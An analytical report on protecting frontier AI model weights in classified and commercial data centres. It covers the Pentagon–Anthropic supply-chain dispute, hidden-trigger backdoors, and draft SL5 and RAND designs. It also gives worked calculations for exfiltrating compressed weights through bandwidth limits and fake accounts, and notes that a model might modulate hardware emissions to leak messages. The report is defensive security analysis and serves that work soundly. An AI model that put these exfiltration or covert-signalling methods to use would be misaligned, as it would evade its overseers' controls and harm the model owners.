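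Venado's hardware suggests that OpenAI had to trust the laboratory with readable weights. The machine has 2,560 Grace Hopper superchips, each combining an Nvidia GPU with Nvidia's Grace CPU, and Nvidia lists confidential computing as unavailable on Grace. The security of the weights therefore probably depends on the laboratory's guards, vetted staff and isolated network. OpenAI arranged for its researchers with security clearances to consult on safety, and promised a "careful and selective review of use cases". Those arrangements concern how scientists use the model and don't establish that OpenAI can check who has copied it.

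When Venado is retired, someone will also have to erase or destroy every drive that held o3's weights, and OpenAI may have to rely on the laboratory's assurance that this was done. Supercomputers at Los Alamos now last about three to five years, so Venado, built in 2024, could be due for replacement between 2027 and 2029.

### Google's isolated cloud

Google supplies both the model and the cloud software. Its air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud runs in a building the customer chooses, and Google, a contractor or the customer can operate it. In 2025 Google announced that the US government had authorised the product for Secret and Top Secret work and that Gemini, its main family of models, could run on it. The authorisation means that agencies may use the product, but it doesn't show that any agency has run Gemini at those levels.

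Google and Nvidia also announced confidential computing for Gemini on these machines, using Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. One stated purpose was to protect the model from unauthorised access. Of the products in the table, this is the clearest public attempt to keep weights from the operator of a classified machine. The customer would still have physical access to the servers, so the laboratory attacks on server memory are relevant.

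### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

A dispute over Claude Gov tested how much power a supplier has over a model it has already delivered. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited two military uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". In February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused.

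On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He signed the formal determinations on 3 March. The determinations rest on two separate laws, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief, and this is why two courts later reached different results.

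The ban on contractors could have affected far more copies of Claude than those on classified networks. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Claude commercially and all have military contracts, so Hegseth's announcement, taken literally, would have made each of them choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. An owner that uses several operators to keep its service available usually assumes that they will not all drop it at once, but an order from a customer they share could make them do so.

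The government's lawyers later conceded to the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a legal summary of the case. They also conceded that no statute supported the wider ban.

The Pentagon's technical case came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports linked the exchange to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested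 the episode was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

### Two courts on the supplier's influence

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. By then the government had stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to installed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

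The law at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California read this as covering covert acts and found no evidence that Anthropic planned any. In her view, a supplier does not become a saboteur by openly insisting on a contract term. She also noted that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model and can test it first. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process.

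Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, thought the judge had given too little weight to the Pentagon's practical problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he argued that a supplier creates uncertainty for military operations when it reserves control over lawful uses of a system the armed forces rely on. This concern applies even without a backdoor, because a commander who has built a plan around Claude could be in difficulty if Anthropic declined to supply the next version.

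The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, took a similar view on 25 September and upheld the second designation by two votes to one, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. The 2018 law in that case is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that good motives were no defence, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

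Anthropic told the court that it had no backdoor or remote kill switch. Judge Gregory Katsas answered for the majority that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". On this reasoning, a supplier with no access to an installed model still has influence over the customer, who will soon need a better one.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the word required deliberate deception. She wrote that the law was not meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

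The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, and neither ruling depends on Anthropic being able to reach into a classified network. Lin looked mainly at what Anthropic could do to a model the Pentagon already had and had tested, while the appeals court gave more weight to later models.

The appeals court is right that training gives a supplier influence, and testing can't rule out every hidden behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it sees one particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion such sequences, so testers who didn't know the right one would almost certainly miss it. Having the weights wouldn't help them much, because nobody can yet determine a model's full behaviour by inspecting its weights. The same is true of OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's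 models, so replacing Anthropic gives the Pentagon a supplier with more acceptable terms but about the same technical risk.

The decision also creates a problem for owners who want to protect weights on a customer's machines. A service that issues decryption keys would let the owner stop a stolen or misused model by refusing to renew its permission to run, but the owner could also switch off a legitimate one. If training future versions gives an owner enough influence to count as a supply-chain risk, being able to switch the model off would presumably be a greater risk. To win a classified contract, an owner may have to give up that protection or let the government control the keys.

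On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

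The government already has one decision in its favour from the same three judges, who declined in April to suspend the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war.

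### The move to several suppliers

The Pentagon went ahead with replacing Claude without waiting for the courts. In early March, its chief information officer had ordered Claude removed within 180 days. On 10 September, about a week after that deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that the work in Maven, Palantir's military intelligence and targeting system, had moved months earlier.

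Maven's users now have ChatGPT and Grok. Michael said users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok faster than either ChatGPT or Anthropic's model. He also wrote the memo against Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge of its replacements. He is more convincing when he says that relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading supplier changes so often.

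The new arrangements grew out of 2025 contracts in which OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic each agreed to develop military prototypes. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon sought in 2026 to extend these agreements to classified networks. Biddle obtained a contract document that called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was a rejected draft. A government lawyer first told Biddle that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the statement.

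If the Pentagon does want models that refuse less, the supplier has to make them, normally by training a variant with different weights. Anyone who stole this variant would have a model with some safeguards already removed. The supplier might therefore need to guard the military version more closely than the commercial one, even though it has less control over the machines that hold the military version.

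Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon against losing any one of them, but it does not reduce the number of places where each supplier's weights can be stolen. Hosting several companies' models on one system could make that system a more attractive target, because a thief who broke in might get all of them. Palantir offers ChatGPT and Grok through the same system, but it is not publicly known whether the two models run on the same machines or under the same administrators.

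Moving users from Claude to another model doesn't delete Claude's weights, and Anthropic cannot delete them from the classified systems itself. Nothing public appears to show whether the operators have destroyed their copies and backups, or whether anyone gave Anthropic proof. Some agencies may also have received newer models. Lin cited April press reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos, despite the designation a month earlier. Those reports do not establish whether the weights were placed on government machines.

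GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's most visible AI service, is a portal for more than three million military staff, civilian employees and contractors. It started with Gemini in December 2025 and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. The portal is not part of the classified record because all three models are authorised at IL5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

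### CoreWeave and Leidos

CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to the largest AI developers, is also preparing to host classified AI. In July 2026 it announced a plan with Leidos, a long-established defence contractor, to run its platform in SCIF-accredited data centres for the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon. According to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026), Leidos will handle accreditation, secure architecture and cyber operations.

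General cloud companies operated the earlier deployments, except at Los Alamos, where a government laboratory did. CoreWeave specialises in AI computing and reaches the classified market by working with a contractor that already knows it. Such partnerships could bring in more companies with suitable machines, since a cloud company has trouble getting clearance for its premises before it has classified work. Constantin describes the constraint as clearance rather than chips.

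How CoreWeave and Leidos divide the work matters more to a model's owner than the CoreWeave brand. If CoreWeave ran the software and Leidos guarded the building, an employee of either company would find it harder to carry out an attack that needed access to both. But Leidos is also taking on cyber operations, so some of its staff might have both kinds of access. The owner would need to know which employees of each company could reach the weights and which company would have to report a theft.

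An AI developer that already rents from CoreWeave would be giving its weights to the same operator at a new site, with Leidos as an additional custodian. Any flaw in the platform that CoreWeave uses for both commercial and classified customers would add to the shared risk q. The arrangement is still only a plan. SCIF accreditation covers the facility, so the computers inside also need their own authorisation before agencies can use them for secret data.

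### What the absence of known thefts is worth

No theft of weights from any of these deployments appears to have been publicly reported, but the record is too short for this to be strong evidence of security. By December 2026, GPT-4 or its successors would have spent just over two and a half years in Microsoft's cloud, Claude nearly two years on the Pentagon's networks, and o3 more than a year on Venado's. Counting each deployment as one custodian gives roughly six custodian-years. Even if the risk of theft were 39% per custodian per year, there would be a 5% chance of no theft in six custodian-years.

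Even that calculation assumes that the public would hear about a theft. The government can classify an incident, and people with clearances can go to prison for revealing it. The model's owner may not know either, as the Claude arrangement shows. If thieves stole weights from every custodian every year but only one theft in five became public, there would still be a 26% chance of no reported theft in six custodian-years.

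Ordinary failures in government clouds can also stay hidden for years. Microsoft's digital escort arrangement lasted nearly a decade before journalists revealed it, and the systems involved apparently held unclassified data, which is easier to report on than anything inside a Top Secret cloud.

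## Standards and designs meant to resist the most capable states

The government wrote its rules for classified networks to protect its own secrets. In 2026 two groups published systems designed specifically to protect model weights. Both aim for SL5, the security level meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. Nobody appears to have built either design, so there is no evidence from audits, break-in attempts or years of service, and judgements of their strength rest on expert opinion.

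The more detailed one is the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, March 2026). It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical track has about 100 members from AI companies, data-centre firms and government. Its acknowledgements list OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's Jason Clinton and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, among others, though being listed does not imply endorsement. The draft covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as those involving buildings and chips. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

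It is intended mainly for a company that is close to automating AI research and gains more from using its best models internally than from selling them. Such a company differs a good deal from one that serves the public through several clouds.

### An isolated network with enclaves inside it

The outer layer of the design is an air-gapped network for developing, training and using models. It can span several buildings, including offices in a city such as San Francisco, as long as every building meets the same requirements.

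This network contains the weight enclaves, smaller isolated zones that hold every machine with direct access to the weights. Each enclave must fit in a single building, and no network connection may join two enclaves directly. The draft sets no limit on how many enclaves an owner can have. To copy a terabyte model from one enclave to another, staff would carry it on encrypted disks.

Only tested and signed programs may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. Researchers could hardly work under that rule all day, so the outer network is looser and lets unreviewed code run in confined machines. For example, a researcher with an idea for making a model answer faster can try it there on a less sensitive model. If it works, colleagues test and sign the program, and the enclave's machines check the signature before running it on the protected model. The results come back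 over a link that carries very little data.

Connections between buildings pass through two encryptors from different suppliers. Both must meet level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a federal standard for cryptographic equipment. The NSA certifies stronger devices, but only the government and its contractors can get them. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether the commercial devices are good enough, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against the strongest states. If companies cannot secure such links, they could not easily train one model across distant sites, because the training data exchanged between sites would have to travel on disks.

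### Protecting accelerators from the machines around them

On today's Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code checks depend on a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the CPU. The draft requires the accelerator to protect itself, even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. When encrypted data arrives, the accelerator closes its memory to the host, decrypts the data and does the calculation. It reopens its memory only after encrypting any outgoing data.

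Accelerators also encrypt everything they send one another. Each has a key built in at manufacture, which it uses to prove its identity to other chips without relying on the host.

Chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models, so the draft calls for tamper protection around the computing cores and memory, where the weights are readable. It suggests that a chip might erase its secrets when it detects an intrusion, but leaves the choice of mechanism to each organisation. Such features have to be included before a chip's design is final, so a buyer cannot have them added once the chips are on sale. The draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will exist by 2028.

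Signed code isn't enough either, because an attacker may be able to combine permitted operations to do something forbidden. For example, the chip is meant to multiply weights by inputs. If an attacker feeds 1 and 0 into the tiny model with weights 0.5 and −2, the output is 0.5, the first weight. Feeding in 0 and 1 gives the second. The attacker can therefore leak the model with a permitted multiplication followed by a permitted copy.

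Thiergart and colleagues suggest two defences. The chip's built-in software could accept operations only in an approved order. Alternatively, the owner could combine many steps into one program, check that it leaks nothing, and allow no smaller pieces to run. They note that current commercial accelerators have no mechanism against such attacks.

### What the draft takes from government rules

The standard is an overlay on NIST's catalogue of controls. The full version will build on IL6, but the group has not yet written the detailed comparison. For buildings, the standard uses part of ICD 705. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous shell, windows are banned unless a safety code requires them, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are not allowed inside.

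| Subject | Government rules | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Cables leaving the secure area | Protected route needed for unencrypted traffic | Protected route for all enclave traffic, even when encrypted |
| Weights in use | No requirement for TEEs at IL6 | Isolation, attestation and tamper protection on the accelerator |
| Data going out | Guards and filters check what leaves | Hardware also caps how fast anything can leave |
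| Staff | Government investigation and clearance | The company's own five-tier vetting |
| Approval of the building | Government official | The company's security chief or site security manager |

In the first three rows, the draft is stricter than the rules it borrows from. It is weaker in the last two because a company would vet its own people and approve its own buildings.

Enclave racks must also sit in enclosures that cut radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. This is partly to guard against spies, and partly because Thiergart and colleagues worry that an advanced model might vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out.

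The five tiers of staff range from people with ordinary corporate access to the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a private version of the questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances. For the top two tiers, the company also interviews the applicant and people who know them. It repeats the screening every 18 months for the bottom tier and every 13 months for the top tier. Only people in the top tier may enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

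### How fast data may leave

The most distinctive rule is the outbound bandwidth limit, a hardware cap on how fast data can leave an enclave. It is meant to work even when every other defence has failed and nobody has noticed the thief. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure, because the right one depends on the attacker and the size of the model. The following numbers are illustrative calculations, and no standard prescribes them.

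If a model takes up S bytes and each of n sites lets out r bytes per second, a thief who uses every site at once needs

T = S / (n × r)

seconds to get all of it. For one site and a terabyte of weights, a limit of 1 megabyte per second gives a million seconds, or about 12 days. At 10 kilobytes per second the time is 100 million seconds, about 3.2 years, by which time the model would probably be out of date.

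If ten sites hold the same weights, each with a limit of 10 kilobytes per second, and each leaks a different tenth, the time needed to leak the full set falls from 3.2 years to about 116 days. This happens even though every site keeps to a limit that looked safe when its designers considered it alone. Each site's limit would have to fall to 1 kilobyte per second to bring the time back to 3.2 years.

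An owner therefore has to set the limit for all custodians together. The draft sets it at each enclave's boundary and does not appear to address the total. The thief in this example would have to be inside all ten sites, which is very unlikely if the break-ins are independent but could happen through a shared flaw (q in the custodian calculation).

A joint limit also weakens the best argument for having many custodians, which is capacity. If all sites together may send out 10 kilobytes per second, an eleventh site adds accelerators but does not let the sites send more answers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user of a text service generates ten pages of 500 words a day. That is about 30 kilobytes, so 10 kilobytes per second would serve roughly 29,000 people. A service with 100 million such users sends out 3 terabytes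 of text a day, three times the size of the model.

Large companies have nonetheless started to use the idea. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" along with its ASL-3 protections. Its systems look for unusual outgoing traffic and can block it. The company hopes eventually to set the limits so low that a thief could hardly get the weights out before being noticed, even after breaking into much of its network. To set up the controls, it first had to work out what data was leaving its systems and why, which it has already found useful in itself.

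Anthropic published no figures with the announcement and said that it was still improving the coverage and maturity of its controls. The announcement is evidence that a company can run some form of limit while serving customers, but not that the limit is tight enough to stop a state or that Anthropic's cloud partners apply the same one.

### Compression helps the thief and the owner

The calculation so far assumes that the thief wants an exact copy, but an inexact one may be enough. Companies already store weights with fewer digits to run models cheaply. They need the result to work immediately, whereas a thief can accept a badly degraded copy and repair it later.

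Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small public model. They sorted its weights into groups, replaced each group with the nearest entry in a short codebook, and then did the same for the remaining errors. This compressed the model to 1.15 bits per weight, which they count as 16 times smaller than the original. They then trained the compressed copy on a billion tokens, around 0.01% of the number used to train the original. Its accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell by only 1.6%. A model that started from random weights did no better than guessing after the same training, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

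The original stored each weight in two bytes. The terabyte model here already uses one byte per weight, so the same method would shrink it by a factor of about seven, to 144 gigabytes. Brown and colleagues also suggest large models may compress much further, perhaps to 0.1 bits per weight. They base this on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, and did not report repairing that model and testing what it could do. The last row of the table is therefore much more speculative than the one above it.

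| Size of the stolen file | One site at 1 MB per second | One site at 10 kB per second | Ten sites at 10 kB per second each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte (uncompressed) | 12 days | 3.2 years | 116 days |
| 144 gigabytes (1.15 bits per weight) | 40 hours | 166 days | 17 days |
| 12.5 gigabytes (0.1 bits per weight) | 3.5 hours | 14 days | 35 hours |

A cautious owner should base the limit on the size of the smallest useful copy of the model, but nobody knows how small that copy could be for a frontier model.

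A slow theft also gives the defenders more time to notice it. If they have a probability d of detecting it on any given day, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − d)^T, where T is now in days. With d at 1%, a thief who needs 166 days has a 19% chance of finishing undetected. Using ten sites cuts the time to 17 days, but the chance is still 19% if each site's monitors are equally good and the first site to detect the theft warns the rest. Without that warning, a thief who is caught at one site can continue at the other nine. Rival cloud companies would need an agreement to share such alarms quickly.

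In practice a thief could rarely use the whole connection. Brown and colleagues consider a thief who has already reached the weights, but inspectors check that all outgoing traffic looks like normal answers. The thief opens fake accounts and hides pieces of the model in the replies. With 100,000 accounts, each receiving 30 kilobytes a day, and a tenth of every reply available for hidden data, the thief can extract 300 megabytes a day. At that rate, the 144-gigabyte copy takes about 16 months to extract. Services that send images, speech or video give the thief far more room to hide data.

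They also tried defences that change the model itself, and preferred a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that identifies a stolen copy. It adds little overhead and is reasonably durable. An owner could give each custodian a different watermark to learn whose copy had leaked, though only after the theft.

Compression can also help the owner. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that ordinary text compresses very well and weights are generally harder to compress. If the enclave compressed its answers to a tenth of their size, the owner could serve ten times as many people under the same limit, or make the limit ten times stricter. The SL5 draft similarly suggests removing a model's intermediate reasoning before the answer leaves the enclave.

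The draft relies on escorts, paired staff and guarded doors to stop someone from carrying out a disk, so the bandwidth limit's effectiveness depends on these physical controls.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a design for a building that only runs finished models. Its scope is narrower than that of the SL5 draft, which is meant to allow for research as well as inference.

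The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with one-way data diodes. For example, a request could arrive through one diode and the answer could leave through another. If an attacker got a malicious request in, data could not return to the attacker on the same line. The outgoing diode would still carry whatever the machines behind it sent, so it would need its own check or limit.

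RAND wants engineers to formally verify the most critical components, including the rules for passing data between the separated parts. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification for every possible input. Testing every input is impractical even for a component that takes two 32-bit numbers, because there are about 18 quintillion possible inputs and trying them all at a billion a second would take 585 years. Formal verification works best on small, simple components, which is one reason RAND wants them purpose-built, down to the circuits, with as few features as possible. A proof would not reveal that the specification was wrong or that someone had altered the chip after the design left the engineers.

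In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides from March 2026, a RAND researcher and a colleague arrived at similar choices (Comer and Young, 2026). They began with the losses they wanted to prevent rather than a list of threats. They drew a generic data centre and removed every step and feature it could do without. The resulting design tolerates delays and interruptions, runs fixed software on custom equipment, has no networking, and needs hardly anyone on site. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside".

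This simplicity makes the design much less useful. An intelligence agency could send in a batch of documents in the evening and read the analysis the next morning, but the design would poorly suit a programmer who wants an answer in seconds or an AI agent that has to browse the web. Its software also could not be updated often. RAND accepts that these constraints limit the design's general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

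RAND also maintains that such a centre can be built now with proven technology. In 2024 it judged SL5 out of reach, and Sella Nevo, that report's first author, later wrote that no existing facility or plan could both fully use and defend a frontier model (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). These positions are compatible because the new design gives up full use. Still, RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its claim that the centre will work remains a forecast. RAND is also more optimistic about hardware than the SL5 draft. A nearly empty, heavily guarded building may reduce the need for tamper-proof chips, but it doesn't remove the risk that someone altered a chip before delivery.

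Such a centre would protect only its own copy, so the design makes most sense for a model that its owner has decided to keep off all commercial clouds. Nevo proposes similar small, inference-only sites that could house models in an emergency if they turn out to be dangerous after training.

### Gaps in the existing standards

These drafts exist partly because the established standards fit AI data centres poorly. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, compared the most widely used standards, including NIST's main catalogue, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, with the needs of a site that trains frontier models. Auditors have certified Anthropic under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, among other standards.

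The review found that the standards work well for the systems they were written for. Ordinary data centres rely mostly on equipment at the edge of the network to inspect incoming and outgoing traffic. In an AI cluster, the heaviest traffic runs between accelerators, too fast for the usual tools to inspect. The standards also do not specifically identify model weights as an asset to protect. During training, a cluster regularly saves checkpoints to recover from crashes, and each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model that may get no more protection than a routine backup.

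Other gaps concern the equipment. Only a few companies make the key hardware, so buyers have little power to demand security features. Controls on the stray signals that equipment emits are rare outside classified sites. A single break-in can spread across a whole cluster through the separate network that administrators use to manage servers.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), NIST draft SP 800-239, explains why that network is so dangerous. Most servers contain a small extra processor that lets staff restart and repair them remotely. It works independently of the operating system and can change how the machine boots. Malicious code planted at this level can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system. In a rented data centre, this processor normally belongs to the operator.

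The NIST draft, which was open for comment until September, acknowledges a lack of established standards for securing AI data centres. It comes closest to addressing shared custody in its description of a three-way "Trust Dilemma" among users, model owners and operators. The dilemma covers the security of users' data and owners' weights, and operators' need to protect their sites from malicious code. For high-security sites, Guo and Tomlinson mention limiting the data rate through the gateways. They also recommend confidential computing, which they describe as keeping data from the operator, but they omit the caveat about physical attacks that the laboratory results warrant.

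Neither document fully meets the needs of an owner that uses several operators. Guo and Tomlinson cover the computing environment and leave buildings, staff and supply chains to a separate effort. The Foundation for American Innovation looked only at training sites with one owner and one tenant, and warned that including inference and other forms of ownership multiplies the complications. For now, it advises starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and writing an AI overlay, which is the method the SL5 draft uses.

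### Cost, lost speed and the limits of private vetting

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The owner in the custodian calculation, who stood to lose $10 billion from a theft, would not spend several times that to prevent one. Nevo argues that the public would bear most of the harm, and that a company that spends heavily on security alone falls behind competitors that don't. He therefore wants the government to own the facilities and run them with private partners, as it does the national laboratories. Small pilots would test the idea first.

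*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) also argues that Washington must stop treating the security of leading AI laboratories as a private business decision. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and should be required to. But government ownership would raise the same problems as classified hosting, including who holds the keys and whether the model's owner would learn of a theft.

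The second drawback is slower work. Thiergart has said that dividing information among staff as strictly as intelligence agencies do would be prohibitively expensive for AI companies, and that few engineers would move to the desert to live beside a data centre. The draft's looser outer network and city offices are meant to address these objections, but nobody has shown how much time they would save.

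Supporters of SL5 reply more broadly that companies need only prepare for it now and can decide later whether to use it. Nevo argues that having the option does not itself slow anyone down. This is a good argument for starting on the buildings and chips, which can't be hurried. It is a weaker answer to the objection that SL5 would slow companies down, because it postpones the slowdown until a company is close to automating its research and least willing to accept one.

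Waiting is also risky because switching to SL5 can't recover weights that someone has already copied. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's own page at the Institute for Security and Technology, AI on the present course will probably reach the threshold for automating research before anyone reaches SL5.

Vetting staff may be the hardest problem for private firms. A company can ask applicants about their foreign contacts but can't check the answers against intelligence files. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may also restrict how closely it can monitor employees. Government clearances are not an easy substitute. Thiergart considers them too slow for the industry, and many of its engineers are not American citizens.

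Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting may fall short of what SL5 requires. They suggest classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers as remedies. Nevo cites nuclear power as a precedent, since federal rules already govern how its workers are screened. Until stronger vetting is available, the draft relies on pairs of employees watching each other.

The same doubt applies to buildings. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify that a site meets the rules, and lists as an open question whether this means much without a government accreditor. The problem is worse with several operators, because each would have its own security chief and its own commercial reasons to certify its sites. The owner of the weights could insist on sending the same outside inspector to all of them.

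### Serving customers under these rules

The SL5 draft forbids any connection to an outside network and states that its network contains nothing the public can reach. Taken literally, this would let employees use the protected model inside the company but prevent customers from using it on their own laptops. RAND's design allows some outside use, for customers who can accept delays and fixed software.

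*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* outlines a possible compromise in which the strongest model would run behind a very tight limit on outgoing data and never write to users directly. A weaker model outside the limit would write the full answers, asking the strong model short questions when it got stuck. If the strong model answered 100 yes-or-no questions per request, it would send out 100 bits, or 12.5 bytes. A limit of 10 kilobytes per second would then allow 69 million requests a day, whereas sending full text would serve only about 29,000 people.

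The quality of the answers would depend on how much help fits into a hundred yeses and noes. That may be plenty for checking a calculation but far too little for writing a long program. The arrangement would still break the draft's ban on outside connections, so it could not count as SL5 without an exception. The weaker model, which customers would talk to, would have to run on ordinary servers, with its weights exposed to the operators much as they are today.
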